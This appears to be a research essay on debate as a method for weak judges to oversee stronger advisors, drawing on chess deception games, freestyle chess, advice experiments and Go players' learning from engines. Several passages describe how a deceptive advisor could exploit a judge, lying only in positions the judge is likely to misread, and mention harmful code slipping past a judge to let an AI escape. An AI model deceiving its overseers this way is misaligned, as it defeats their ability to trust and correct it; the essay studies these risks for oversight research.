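The results of a plan also depend on chance, and Irving and colleagues had no good answer to that. Without chance, advisors who disagree about a long sequence of events can narrow the dispute to a single step, as with the primes. When chance is involved, a liar can describe a sequence that is extremely unlikely as a whole even though every step is plausible, so an honest advisor can't point to any one step and call it false. For example, if each of 20 independent steps goes well with probability 0.7, all 20 go well less than once in a thousand attempts.

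### Does chess make the test too easy?

Another commenter on the first game thought chess was a tough choice for testing debate, because advisors with enough time can basically play out the game. The judge then has almost nothing to do, and the experiment measures how well the advisors play chess.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) lists the requirements for a good test of debate. The experimenter must know the right answer, the wrong answer must be plausible, and the judge must be able to check some of the facts. The question must also be one that a debater couldn't settle by writing out a complete proof within the limits of the debate. A short forced checkmate fails this requirement. Most chess positions meet it easily, since a complete proof could take millions of lines. A full playout is much shorter because the opponent cooperates in choosing one line.

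An experimenter could keep the judge involved by limiting how far the advisors may play. For example, the judge might have to evaluate the position after each advisor has made six moves. Six moves wouldn't have been enough for the reader who chose h4. But if different judges saw playouts of different lengths, comparing their accuracy would show how far the advisors need to play before a judge can choose well between them.

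Some disputes would remain unsettled at any reasonable limit, and Irving and colleagues want debaters to be able to admit this. Suppose the limit is 100 moves and Alice says the game will take longer. She then tries to prolong it while Bob tries to win quickly. If Bob hasn't won by move 100, Alice has shown that the limit was too short to settle the question. The judge still doesn't know who is winning, but hasn't been persuaded of something false.

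### What happens with weak judges?

Irving and Askell expect debate to amplify whatever abilities the judge has. Above some threshold of ability, a judge can follow arguments that they could never have thought of, and debate leads them to the truth. Below it, the debaters learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. With full playouts, the threshold in chess is very low, because anyone can learn to recognise checkmate in an afternoon. Without full playouts, most people might fall below it.

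They tried a few informal debates about theoretical computer science, with experts as debaters and laypeople as judges. In the first, even the layperson who was present misunderstood the question and, as a result, believed the expert who was lying. The honest expert didn't know what the judge was thinking, so never corrected the mistake. For the next debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout.

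Experiments with reading comprehension have had mixed results. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael describe earlier work in which debate didn't make judges more accurate, and later work on the same set of questions in which it did. In their own experiment, training language models to debate against copies of themselves made the judge more accurate. The debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't fully see, so they knew more than the judge but didn't necessarily reason better. A chess advisor and a judge see the same board, so chess tests a gap in skill.

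Engels and colleagues tried to model how such gaps affect oversight. They gave each language model a general rating g and estimated its rating in a particular role, such as judge or debater, as

- E₁, if g is below g₁
- E₁ + α(g − g₁), if g is between g₁ and g₂
- E₂, if g is above g₂

Below g₁, the system is too weak for the task and a little more ability doesn't help, as with a toddler at chess. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general ability adds α points in the role. Above g₂, more ability brings no further gain, as with two perfect players of noughts and crosses. The standard Elo formula then turns the two role ratings into a probability that oversight succeeds.

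The estimated success rate of 51.7% for debate at a 400-point gap is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested their measure of honesty's advantage on 100 school maths problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models as the advisors, some of which had a calculator. Their reported score is twice the difference between the probability that the judge gives a truthful system's answer and the probability that it gives a lying system's answer, so the maximum is 2.

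| What the judge hears | Score | Difference in probability |
|---|---|---|
| no arguments | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| one argument for one answer | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| one advisor, whom the judge can question | 0.28–0.37 | 0.14–0.18 |
| a debate between two advisors | 1.37–1.42 | 0.68–0.71 |

Debate did best, but the improvement was modest. The average probability the judge assigned to the right answer rose from about 81% after hearing nothing to around 85% after a debate. That difference is uncertain because there were so few questions and only one judge. More rounds of debate didn't help, though Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest the problems may have been too simple for extra rounds to matter.

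The poor result for questioning a single advisor is more striking, because the judge would have done much better to ignore the advisor completely. In Willis's open debate, the reader similarly came to trust the deceptive advisor after asking it several questions. That reader had two advisors, but neither could respond to the other, so it was more like questioning each separately. Letting the judge ask questions may help only if an opponent can contradict the answers, as in Irving and Askell's debates.

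An average score can also hide the failures that matter most. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend that future work examine the worst cases, because one piece of harmful code that gets past the judge could be enough for an AI system to escape. Chess has the same problem when one move decides the game.

Zane's games took hours and needed five participants, so one commenter suggested filling every role with language models that had access to chess engines of different strengths. An experimenter could then run thousands of games, with and without playouts. Some games should have no liars, to separate the damage done by deception from the damage done by suspicion, which hurt Le Mercier and colleagues' all-honest teams.

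## Humans choosing between chess engines that are all trying to help

For decades, chess players have run a version of this experiment without liars. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, introduced advanced chess, in which each player may use engines during the game. Freestyle chess later allowed teams of several people with several engines. None of the engines is designed to make the human lose, but the human who makes the final choice is still a judge, because the engines play better chess. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, wrote that a $50 home computer program would crush most grandmasters.

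### The amateurs who won in 2005

Several grandmasters entered the online 2005 PAL/CSS Freestyle tournament with engines and human colleagues, but the winner was ZackS, a team of two amateurs from New Hampshire. Steven Cramton had a USCF rating of 1685, and Zackary Stephen's was just under 1400. In the final they won 2.5 to 1.5 against grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had engines and a colleague rated above 2600. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), many people suspected that Kasparov was secretly helping them, which he denied.

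Cramton and Stephen explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They used three ordinary computers and mostly ran two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They began with a few candidate moves, usually three at most, drawn from their own experience or from agreement among the engines. Cramton and Stephen each explored different lines, and when one found something strong, they looked at it together and compared the engines' evaluations. They also knew how each engine tended to evaluate particular kinds of positions, and tried to look further ahead than it had searched.

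The team sometimes overruled the engines. On move 23 of the game that decided the final, almost every engine ranked h3 first. The team played Qe3 instead, so that Dobrov would have to move his queen before he could advance his central pawns, and played h3 a move later. But they did much of their work before the game. Stephen had tested the opening in hundreds of engine games, and the team was still following this preparation on move 17.

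Kasparov concluded from the tournament that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone, and even to a strong human with a machine and a worse process (De Cremer and Kasparov, 2021).

The result doesn't support so strong a conclusion. One game decided the final, and the other three were draws. Nobody measured the quality of anyone's process separately, and inferring that ZackS had the better process because they won is circular. Nobody entered ZackS's engines on the same computers without ZackS, either. The closest comparison is Hydra, a chess supercomputer whose two entries both missed the quarter-finals, as ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* reported, but Hydra was a different program on different hardware. The tournament does show that two people who were far weaker than their advisors could use them well enough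 to beat grandmasters who had advisors of their own.

### What happened as engines improved

Nickel (2007) reported in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* that an engine running on a 32-processor machine, without human help, came first among 112 participants in the qualifying stage of the sixth PAL/CSS freestyle tournament. It finished only sixth in the final. Vasik Rajlich won the final together with his wife Iweta, an International Master, according to Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007).

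In the University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used Stockfish 4 to grade the moves in 850 freestyle performances and 849 by engines alone, all from 2005 to 2008. Freestyle teams had 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's first choice. They did slightly worse than the engines on average error per move, which is closer to what matters for winning. Some of the engine games had longer time limits, which favours the engines, so this is roughly a tie.

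The economist Tyler Cowen, who has written about freestyle chess, thought humans might soon have nothing to add to the engines. In Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), he listed several ways humans could help, such as managing the clock or setting a trap in the opening. The most important was to notice where engines disagree and have them look more closely at those lines. This takes time, and some players he cited believed humans no longer added anything at 90 minutes per game but still did at a day per move. Cowen expected disagreements between the best engines to become harder to find. He also thought it would get harder to know which engine to trust without the obvious weaknesses of older engines, such as handling blocked pawns badly.

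Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, followed 112 players across three kinds of tournament. In conventional chess the humans played alone, in "centaur" chess they consulted engines, and in engine chess they chose and tuned an engine, then left it to play. In conventional games, a rating about 180 points higher raised a player's chance of winning by around 22 percentage points. In centaur games, the players' and engines' ratings made almost no difference.

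Players whose past centaur results were one standard deviation better were about 7.6 percentage points more likely to win a centaur game. So using engines well seems to be a skill that has little to do with being good at chess. That skill may include more than judging advice, because centaur players also choose their engines, adjust the settings and prepare openings. And since both sides in these games had a human and an engine, we can't tell from the results whether the human improved on the engine alone.

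Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, give a simple definition of what one would have to show. If P is performance, H the human and A the AI system, then

synergy = P(H + A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

A beginner with Stockfish plays much better than a beginner alone, but worse than Stockfish alone if the beginner ever replaces a good Stockfish move with a worse one. Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped 84 chess studies, and only seven of them assessed whether humans and AI complement each other.

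### Why draws don't settle the question

Correspondence chess gives the human plenty of time. In the 32nd world championship final, which ran from June 2020 to October 2022, players had 50 days for every ten moves and could use engines. *32nd ICCF WC statistics* reports that 119 of the 136 games were draws, or 87.5%. One player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games. Without his games, 116 of 120 were draws, or about 97%. The American Jon Edwards won the title on tie-breaks with two wins and fourteen draws.

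The next final looked even more prone to draws, with 55 by late November 2023. One commenter in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023) believed that all the players checked their moves with Stockfish, and said he wouldn't be surprised if the only win came from somebody miscopying the engine's move.

These numbers don't prove that the human has become useless. The Algorithmic Bridge says that AI is now "ultrahuman" at chess, meaning that no human can improve its results. That may well be true, but humans could still be finding better moves than their engines without changing the results, as long as the engines' moves were already good enough to draw. For example, a player's judgement could gain a tenth of a pawn and the game could still end in a draw.

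Draws were also becoming more common among strong players without engines at the board. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, wrote that proper play by both sides should lead to a draw, but three-quarters of the games in his 1886 match had a winner. Fewer than a quarter of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five world championship matches had a winner, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022).

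Edwards thinks humans still contribute. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), he wrote that his best ideas in the final were "computer checked but human inspired and directed", and that engines fall short at long-term planning when the pawn structure is fixed. His best example is a 119-move draw against an opponent called Osipov. He needed Osipov to advance a pawn by one square, and spent 38 moves making him do it. In a comment quoted in *32nd World Correspondence Champion is an American*, he said no computer would have considered or found the sequence.

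Edwards's claim is hard to check with an engine. If the human is trying to improve on Stockfish, grading the moves with Stockfish will tend to count every departure from its choices as a mistake, including the good ones. A stronger engine, or Stockfish given far more time, would grade the moves better.

A better test would start from positions where one side's advantage is nearly enough to win, so that small improvements would change results. A human with an engine could play both sides of each position against the same engine alone, with equal hardware and time. Correspondence organisers have begun doing something similar for other reasons. A participant in Uski's thread *ICCF tries to value draws* mentioned a new high-level event with openings of the kind that engine championships impose to avoid draws. But unless engines also enter alone, such an event will show which humans use engines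 best, as centaur chess did, and not whether they choose better moves than the engine would.

### A simulated judge

Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, made all the comparisons by replacing the human with programs. The two advisors were Maia, which imitates human players rated about 1900, and Leela, which learned by playing against itself. When both recommended the same move, the team played it. When they disagreed, a third program, the judge, chose between them. The team played 1,000 games against Stockfish with each kind of judge. Leela was at first slightly weaker than Maia.

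| Who chose the moves | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.352 |
| Maia alone | 0.400 |
| a strong engine choosing between them | 0.478–0.501 |
| a network trained to choose between them | 0.544 |
| a judge that could simulate everyone's later moves | 0.799 |

The strong engine would have scored about 0.94 if it had played the games itself, but it was only a moderately good judge of other players' moves. It evaluated each recommendation as if it would play the rest of the game, when Maia and Leela would. The trained network did better even though it didn't see the recommended moves. During training, the researchers played out both moves whenever the advisors disagreed, and the network learned from the results which advisor to trust in which positions. This fits the experience of ZackS, who had modest ratings but knew their engines' habits.

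Shoresh and Loewenstein then replaced Leela with stronger versions and strengthened the opponent to match. At the smallest of three gaps in strength between the advisors, the engine judge and the trained network still improved on Leela alone, but at the two larger gaps neither did. The judge that could simulate later moves still found a few important positions where the move from Maia, the weaker advisor, was worth playing, but the realistic judges could no longer identify those positions.

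That is a third possibility for correspondence chess. Humans may sometimes have better ideas than their engines but be unable to recognise when.

### Experiments with good and bad advice

*When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap* (Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul, 2025) describes an experiment that, unlike a tournament, controlled how good the advice was. The advisors were people, not engines. In the experiment, 102 tournament players in Lebanon evaluated 20 positions by picking one of four answers, from a large advantage for White to a large advantage for Black. They then saw an advisor's answers and could change their own. One advisor, rated 2335, was right 75% of the time. The other, an unrated casual player, was right only 15% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

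About half the players knew which advisor they had, and the rest knew only that the two were equally likely. The table shows how often players adopted the advisor's answer when it differed from their own.

| Advisor | Lower-rated players | Higher-rated players |
|---|---|---|
| known to be the expert | 39.2% | 42.5% |
| known to be the casual player | 14.0% | 9.5% |
| could be either | 27.3% | 15.3% |

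People mostly rejected bad advice when they knew its source, but they also rejected most of the expert's advice. When they didn't know the source, Bouacida and colleagues found no evidence that they could tell good advice from bad. These players got about 37% of their answers right. If they had copied every answer they received, they would have got about 45%, the average of the two advisors. Rejecting so much advice would give them some protection against a liar, but they would also lose most of the benefit of an honest expert.

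Even perfect advice can make a player's later moves worse. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment in which about 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with official titles, played full games with occasional help. The system either showed them the best move or said only that the position was important. Players who saw the move usually played it, then made more mistakes on the following moves. Those who got only the warning improved less at that moment but also played better afterwards. One participant admitted to getting lazy and trusting the moves without calculating. The system never gave bad advice, so the experiment couldn't measure how often a lazy player would have accepted it.

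Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which chess players receive engine advice and the experimenter varies how often that advice is wrong. Muireall's two-engine baseline would come close, but nobody has tested it.

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) contrasts two kinds of explanation that players might get with a chess puzzle. "This move is the most advantageous" gives them no new information, while "This forks the king and rook with your pawn" is a claim they can check on the board. Informative explanations should make bad advice easier to reject, but experiments in other fields are discouraging. Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions with AI advice. The students trusted the advice more when it was explained, so explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 when it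 was wrong.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found something similar with advice that was right 75% of the time. People correctly followed or overrode the advice in 61.8% of cases. Giving them explanations and a more detailed breakdown raised this to 66.9%, still below the 75% they would have reached by always following it. They followed the advice more often but were no better at telling when it was wrong.

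### Errors that nobody chooses

Two fallible advisors can be very useful to a judge who is weaker than both. Suppose every position offers one good move and one bad one, and each advisor is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on the good move 81% of the time, agree on the bad one 1% of the time and disagree 18% of the time. When they agree, they are right 81 times out of 82, or about 99% of the time. The judge can accept those moves and think only about the disagreements, as freestyle players did.

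The judge still has to do better than chance when the advisors disagree. Settling disagreements by coin toss gives 90% accuracy overall, the same as following one advisor blindly. Choosing correctly in 70% of disagreements raises this to 93.6%. If both advisors make the same mistakes, they never disagree, so the judge is right 90% of the time and gets no warning about the other 10%. Correspondence players who all check their moves with Stockfish are close to this situation.

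If one advisor is replaced with a liar who knows what the honest advisor will say, agreement between the two can add nothing to the honest advisor's word. Suppose the honest advisor is wrong in ten of 100 positions, and the liar agrees each time. The liar also agrees with 85 of the 90 good recommendations and opposes the other five. When the two agree, they are right 85 times out of 95, or about 89%, while the honest advisor alone is right 90% of the time. Alex faced this problem on move 17 of the first deception game, when the honest advisor agreed with a liar's bad move.

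The five disagreements are no longer a fair sample either, because the liar picked ones the judge was likely to get wrong. A judge who usually gets 70% of disagreements right may get none of these right. The judge would then be right 85% of the time overall, which is worse than with the honest advisor alone.

Knowing the advisors' habits is also less useful against a liar. Cramton and Stephen could study Fritz's weaknesses because Fritz kept making the same kinds of mistakes whether or not anyone had noticed them. Shoresh and Loewenstein's network also learned which advisor to follow from a long record of games. A liar who knew what the network had learned could lie only in the positions where the network was most likely to follow its advice.

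## How much professional Go players improved after AlphaGo

Professional Go players can study with engines as much as they like but cannot use them during a match. Their games therefore show how well they play without an engine's help after studying with one, which nobody tested with Alex or Max.

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one, according to Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing*. Professionals could replay these games, but DeepMind did not let them use the program. The first publicly available engine stronger than any human came in February 2017, with an update to a program called Leela, according to *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023). Its open-source successor, Leela Zero, came out that October.

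### Grading 5.8 million moves

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured how professionals' moves changed between 1950 and 2021. They took the first 60 moves of each game in a large database, about 5.8 million moves in all. For each position, they used KataGo to generate its own move, then to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the one the player actually made. This took 10,000 simulated game patterns per decision, or 58 billion in total.

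The difference between the two estimates gives the decision quality index:

index = 100 − (win % after KataGo's move − win % after the human's move)

If KataGo's move would give Black a 54% chance of winning and Black's actual move gives 51.5%, the actual move gives up 2.5 percentage points and scores 97.5. A player who plays KataGo's move scores 100. A player who is losing can still score well, because a move that lowers the chance of winning from 30% to 27.5% also scores 97.5.

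Shin and colleagues tracked the index over time using each player's median score per year. They then estimated the effect of the year, controlling for differences between players. Without that control, the arrival of a talented generation could look like everybody getting better. Because the median describes a typical move, it can stay the same even when a player improves by no longer making rare but terrible moves.

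The typical move hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, which surprised the researchers. It then improved sharply. In a separate analysis of all individual moves, most kinds of move scored about 0.6 points higher after superhuman engines arrived.

Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so an improvement of 0.6 percentage points per move adds up to 18 points. By move 60, a player who had improved this much would have a 68% chance of winning an otherwise even game against one who hadn't. This is KataGo's estimate, which assumes very strong play from there on, so a human would win less often from the same position. Ratings couldn't show the improvement because they only measure players relative to one another, and the opponents were studying with engines too.

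Choi and colleagues found a similar improvement with a different engine. They used Leela Zero to evaluate the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019. Before Leela's update in February 2017, the average move lowered the player's win probability by 2.47 percentage points compared with the engine's choice. Afterwards the loss was 0.756 points smaller, a reduction of about 30%.

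Both studies leave out most of the game. An average game between Korean professionals lasts 216 moves, according to *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021), so even 60 moves are little more than a quarter of it. This earlier study graded whole games and found improvement only in each player's first 50 moves. From there until about move 140, professionals played no better than before. The 2023 study looked only at the opening because that was where players seemed to have learned something, so its result doesn't show that they improved at Go as a whole.

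### Were the new moves better?

Shin and colleagues suspected that engines had helped by getting players to abandon old habits. To measure novelty, they compared every game with all the earlier ones in the database and found the first move that made its sequence unique. The novelty index is 60 minus the number of that move, so a game that first departs from earlier games at move 10 scores 50, and one that departs at move 8 scores 52.

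The index tends to fall over time because each new game adds to the known sequences and makes it harder to be original, but it rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

They then tested whether novelty went together with quality. Let A be 1 for moves played after superhuman engines arrived and 0 for earlier ones, and let N be 1 for the novel move in each game and 0 for all others. Their estimate, after allowing for the player and the move number, was

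change in quality = 0.598A − 0.608N + 0.515AN

which gives these scores relative to an ordinary move before the engines:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Novel moves improved by 1.1 points, nearly twice as much as ordinary ones. They had been 0.6 points worse than ordinary moves, and the gap shrank to about 0.1. Shin and colleagues write that novel moves "became associated with higher decision quality", which is true compared with earlier novel moves but not with ordinary moves of the same period.

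Novel moves also can't directly explain much of the overall improvement. Each game has only one, so they make up about one in 60 of the moves studied and, by these figures, account for about 3% of the total gain. They would matter more if an original opening also led to better moves later, but the regression doesn't test this. Shin and colleagues list as an open question whether engines improved play by increasing novelty.

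Other measures of variety make the period look less adventurous. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) counted corner patterns, the standard exchanges of about eight moves with which players settle a corner of the board. For 15 years the four most popular patterns had made up 8–13% of those played, but after engines became public their share rose to as much as 37%. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) examined the first two moves of professional games up to 2024. The mix of openings changed abruptly in 2018, but the pace of change returned to its pre-AlphaGo level within a few years.

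These findings are compatible. If players all adopt the same few new corner patterns but combine them differently, whole-board sequences become original sooner even though their parts become more alike. So the novelty index may partly reflect a shared change of fashion.

### Did the engines cause the improvement?

The 2023 study compares professionals before and after the engines arrived. It has no comparison group of professionals without engines over the same years, so something else could have caused the improvement.

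Other changes in professional Go probably don't explain the improvement that began when strong engines became available. Players could play opponents online from the early 1990s and study large databases of games. The player community grew and became more international, and the compensation White receives for moving second rose in steps over the decades. But these changes were mostly gradual and came well before 2016, and the index stayed almost flat through all of them.

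But the style of play was already changing before AlphaGo. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. This dependence rose from about 2008, when engines much weaker than AlphaGo were starting to improve, and peaked between 2016 and 2019. The measure tracks style rather than move quality, so it doesn't contradict the flat line in quality, but the early rise does make the change in 2016 look less abrupt.

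Choi and colleagues found that move quality was already rising before February 2017, but by only 0.007 points per quarter. Afterwards the quarterly gain was 0.116 points larger, an increase of about 17 times the earlier trend. They admit that they have no clean control group either. They compared younger players with older ones, but some of the older players had presumably used engines too.

The best comparison group, from Shin, Kim and Kim, is South Korean professionals doing military service. South Korean men must serve 18 to 24 months before they turn 29. During that time a professional can play in at most one tournament a month and has little access to a powerful computer. The researchers used the Go engine Leela Zero to evaluate 1.3 million moves from 2014 to 2020, and compared players who were serving with players who were not. After Leela Zero came out, the players with access to engines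 got significantly closer to its level, while those in the military showed no clear improvement.

This is much better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, because both groups lived through the same years. But few professionals are in the military at any one time and they play few games, so the study could easily have missed a modest improvement among them. Military service also cut them off from other professionals, so they may have lacked contact with colleagues who had studied with engines as much as access to the engines themselves.

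The timing also suggests that the engines caused the improvement. Between AlphaGo's victory and the release of Leela Zero, professionals could study AlphaGo's moves, but their play barely improved. The large gains came once they could run a superhuman program at home.

### When the teacher is also the grader

Professionals train with engines such as Leela Zero and KataGo, and the researchers grade their moves with the same engines. A player who imitates the engines will get a better grade whether or not the moves are better.

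Suppose two moves are equally good, but KataGo rates one at 50% and the other at 49%. A professional who switches from the second to the first after studying with KataGo gains a point on the index without playing any better. The average improvement is only about 0.6 points, so small biases like this could account for a good part of it if players picked up enough of them.

Professional Go players picked up some of the engines' moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) describes work that replayed 300 years of human games with an engine similar to AlphaGo's successor. Human moves matched the engine's choices much more often from 2017 on, which suggests that players were copying engines.

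Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether memorised engine moves could explain their results. They first removed every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total. The remaining moves also improved, so players were not just reproducing the engine's first choices.

But a move can differ from KataGo's choice and still come from an engine. Players may have learned KataGo's second choice, or another program's first choice. KataGo's own choice can also change as it searches. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the top move from its neural network alone matches its choice after a search in only 74% of positions. Those positions came from the middle of strong amateurs' games, so the figure may be different for professional openings. Even so, a player who had perfectly learned the network's top moves would often have seemed to be choosing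 moves independently.

Next, they looked at moves 21 to 50, where quality also rose. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, so players could no longer be reciting a whole game from memory. But players can also memorise parts of a game. The board has four corners, and an eight-move pattern in each would fill 32 moves. A professional could play all four patterns from memory in a game that was new as a whole.

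They also found that players' replies improved when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred sequence. Learning only the engine's ideal line would not easily explain this. But professionals could also have learned the engine's best answers to common inferior moves, which they have good reason to study.

To test whether players were copying new ideas from engine games, the researchers generated 600,000 moves from games that the engine played against itself and added them to the database as if they had been played just before the engines arrived. If players had been copying, many of their moves would no longer have counted as new, but the rise in novelty hardly changed. Removing the novel moves that matched KataGo's choice didn't eliminate the rise either.

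Together, these checks make it unlikely that memorisation explains all of the improvement. They don't remove the bias in the grading, because KataGo would also give higher marks to players who had learned to favour the kinds of moves it rates highly and played them in new positions.

Grading with a different engine helps only if the second engine has different biases. Choi and colleagues found a similar improvement with Leela Zero, but like KataGo, it combines neural networks with search and learned by playing against itself. Cerioli and colleagues compared the two engines' predictions of who would control each empty point in 50 positions, and the correlation was mostly between 0.70 and 0.98. They warn that grading with KataGo may favour players that resemble it, and that some arrangements of stones cause systematic errors in engines of this kind.

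There is still good reason to think much of the improvement is real. These engines beat every human, so their choice of moves can't be mostly a matter of style. Choi and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to fewer large mistakes, which are harder to dismiss as differences in style than moves the engine rates one point worse. They also found that the improvement in move quality helped players win games, and who wins doesn't depend on the engine's ratings.

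A more independent test would have people play out positions in which professionals played one move before 2016 and now usually play another. Pairs of equally strong humans would continue from both moves, and the results would show whether the new move is better for people. It might not be, even if KataGo is right about it, because a move that is excellent for an engine can be too difficult for a human to follow up.

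### The remaining gap

Professionals are still far behind Go programs. In the study by Choi and colleagues, their average loss per move in the opening fell from 2.47 points to about 1.7, so roughly 70% of the gap remained.

The gap is larger later in the game. Cerioli and colleagues counted a move as an error if it lost at least three points of territory by KataGo's estimate. In the part of each game before either side's chance of winning had passed 90%, professionals since 2016 made errors on 4.4% of moves and the engines on 2.1%. The researchers excluded later moves because an engine that is winning easily will give away points to play safe, and an engine that is losing hopelessly often plays on when a human would resign. With those moves included, the engines made errors on 21% of moves and the humans on 5%. The sample included some weak engines, so the best ones presumably do better than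 2.1%.

The professionals made almost no errors of this size in their first 40 moves. Their error rate rose to between 5 and 10% in the middle of the game and approached 15% near the end, while the engines' rate stayed low throughout. The 2023 study didn't examine the later part of the game, where humans have the most left to learn.

The ratings are even more lopsided. According to Beheim, no human has reached an Elo rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, reached 5,185. Taken literally, a gap of 1,285 points means a human rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600, though the comparison is rough, as it is with chess engines.

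### Learning from an honest engine

These professionals knew that their engines were stronger than they were and had been built to find winning moves, so they were nearly always right to believe the engines. Because nobody was trying to deceive the players, their scores can't show whether they would have rejected deliberately bad advice.

The professionals also had far better conditions than the judges in Zane's games. They could spend months on a position, try any reply and see the engine's response.

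A player who becomes stronger doesn't necessarily become a better judge of other people's recommendations. In Shoresh and Loewenstein's chess simulations, an engine much stronger than both of its advisors was only moderately good at choosing between them. For Go professionals, the difficult case would be a recommendation unlike anything they would play themselves. AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would choose one of the moves it played against Lee. The game records don't show how many professionals would have accepted that move from an advisor they had no reason to trust, or how many would have accepted an equally strange move that was bad.

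Professionals may have found this kind of judgement difficult before they had engines. The quality of their first ten moves seems to have risen slightly in the 1980s and then fallen again. Shin and colleagues suggest that players may have discovered better openings, failed to appreciate them and gone back to worse ones. Beheim describes a reply near the middle of the top edge that was becoming popular in the early 1990s and had a respectable record. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, called it poor, and it soon disappeared from professional play. Players can now use KataGo to check his judgement.

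## What Go players learned from engines, and how

A Go player can invade a corner at the 3-3 point, three lines in from each edge. Professionals long considered this a poor move early in the game, because the textbook sequence that follows wins the corner but makes the opponent too strong outside it. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo made the invasion work by leaving out some of the textbook exchanges. This leaves the corner slightly less secure but gives the opponent less influence outside it.

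A professional who memorised AlphaGo's sequence and one who understood why AlphaGo skips those exchanges would play the same moves the next time the position came up, and an engine would rate their moves equally. The difference in understanding would show only when the opponent did something new or somebody recommended a move they had never studied.

### AlphaGo's moves and Leela Zero's evaluations

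Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, asked what players need to see to learn from an engine. They used Leela Zero to calculate their Human-AI Gap for each move, which is the loss that the decision quality index subtracts from 100. Across 1,357,523 moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020, the average gap was 3.49 percentage points and the median was 1.68. Some very bad moves pulled the average well above the median.

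The gap doesn't show how a player found a move. In September 2020 a professional secretly used an engine in an online tournament game and later confessed. The player's average gap over the first 50 moves was 1.02 in that game and 2.35 in the other 51 games of their career. Someone who had memorised the same moves beforehand or worked them out at the board would have had the same gap.

AlphaGo's published games contained only its moves, and professionals heatedly debated the reasons for them. Leela Zero ran on players' own computers and, with a program such as Lizzie, displayed several candidate moves, the chance of winning after each, and the continuation it expected. Players could also try a move of their own and see how the engine would exploit it.

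Because the gap did not clearly narrow until Leela Zero came out, Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned from the engine's "reasoning process" and got little from its moves alone. They recommend that AI systems meant to improve human decisions produce output people can understand without memorising it.

The term "reasoning process" overstates what players saw. Choi and colleagues point out that AI gives feedback on whether a choice is good but doesn't yet explain why. A win rate of 54% gives no reason for a move. A continuation comes closer because it may show which stones die, but the player still has to work out why the alternatives fail.

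These tools also make memorising much easier, because the win rates show which moves to learn and the continuations show what follows. So even if win rates and continuations caused the whole improvement, players may still have learned by rote.

### How well does the timing support this?

AlphaGo gave players far less material than the later engines did.

| Date | What players could study |
|---|---|
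| March 2016 | AlphaGo's five games against Lee Sedol |
| January 2017 | 60 online games that AlphaGo played under the name Master |
| February 2017 | an update to Leela, the first public engine stronger than any human |
| May 2017 | 50 games that AlphaGo played against itself |
| October 2017 | Leela Zero, followed by tools such as Lizzie |
| February 2019 | a Windows version of the engine ELF OpenGo, with its analysis of 87,000 professional games |

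Until January 2017, players had very few of AlphaGo's games to learn from. An engine at home will produce a move for any position, so players would have learned much more from Leela Zero than from AlphaGo's game records even if it had shown only its moves. The amount of material and the kind of information changed together, so the timing of players' improvement can't show how much each contributed. The tools also kept improving after 2017. Facebook AI (2019), for example, released ELF OpenGo as a training aid.

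Shin and colleagues treat the 19 months between AlphaGo's victory and Leela Zero as a period in which players saw only moves, but after the February 2017 update, a superhuman engine was publicly available for the last eight of those months. If access to such engines matters, players should have started improving before October 2017.

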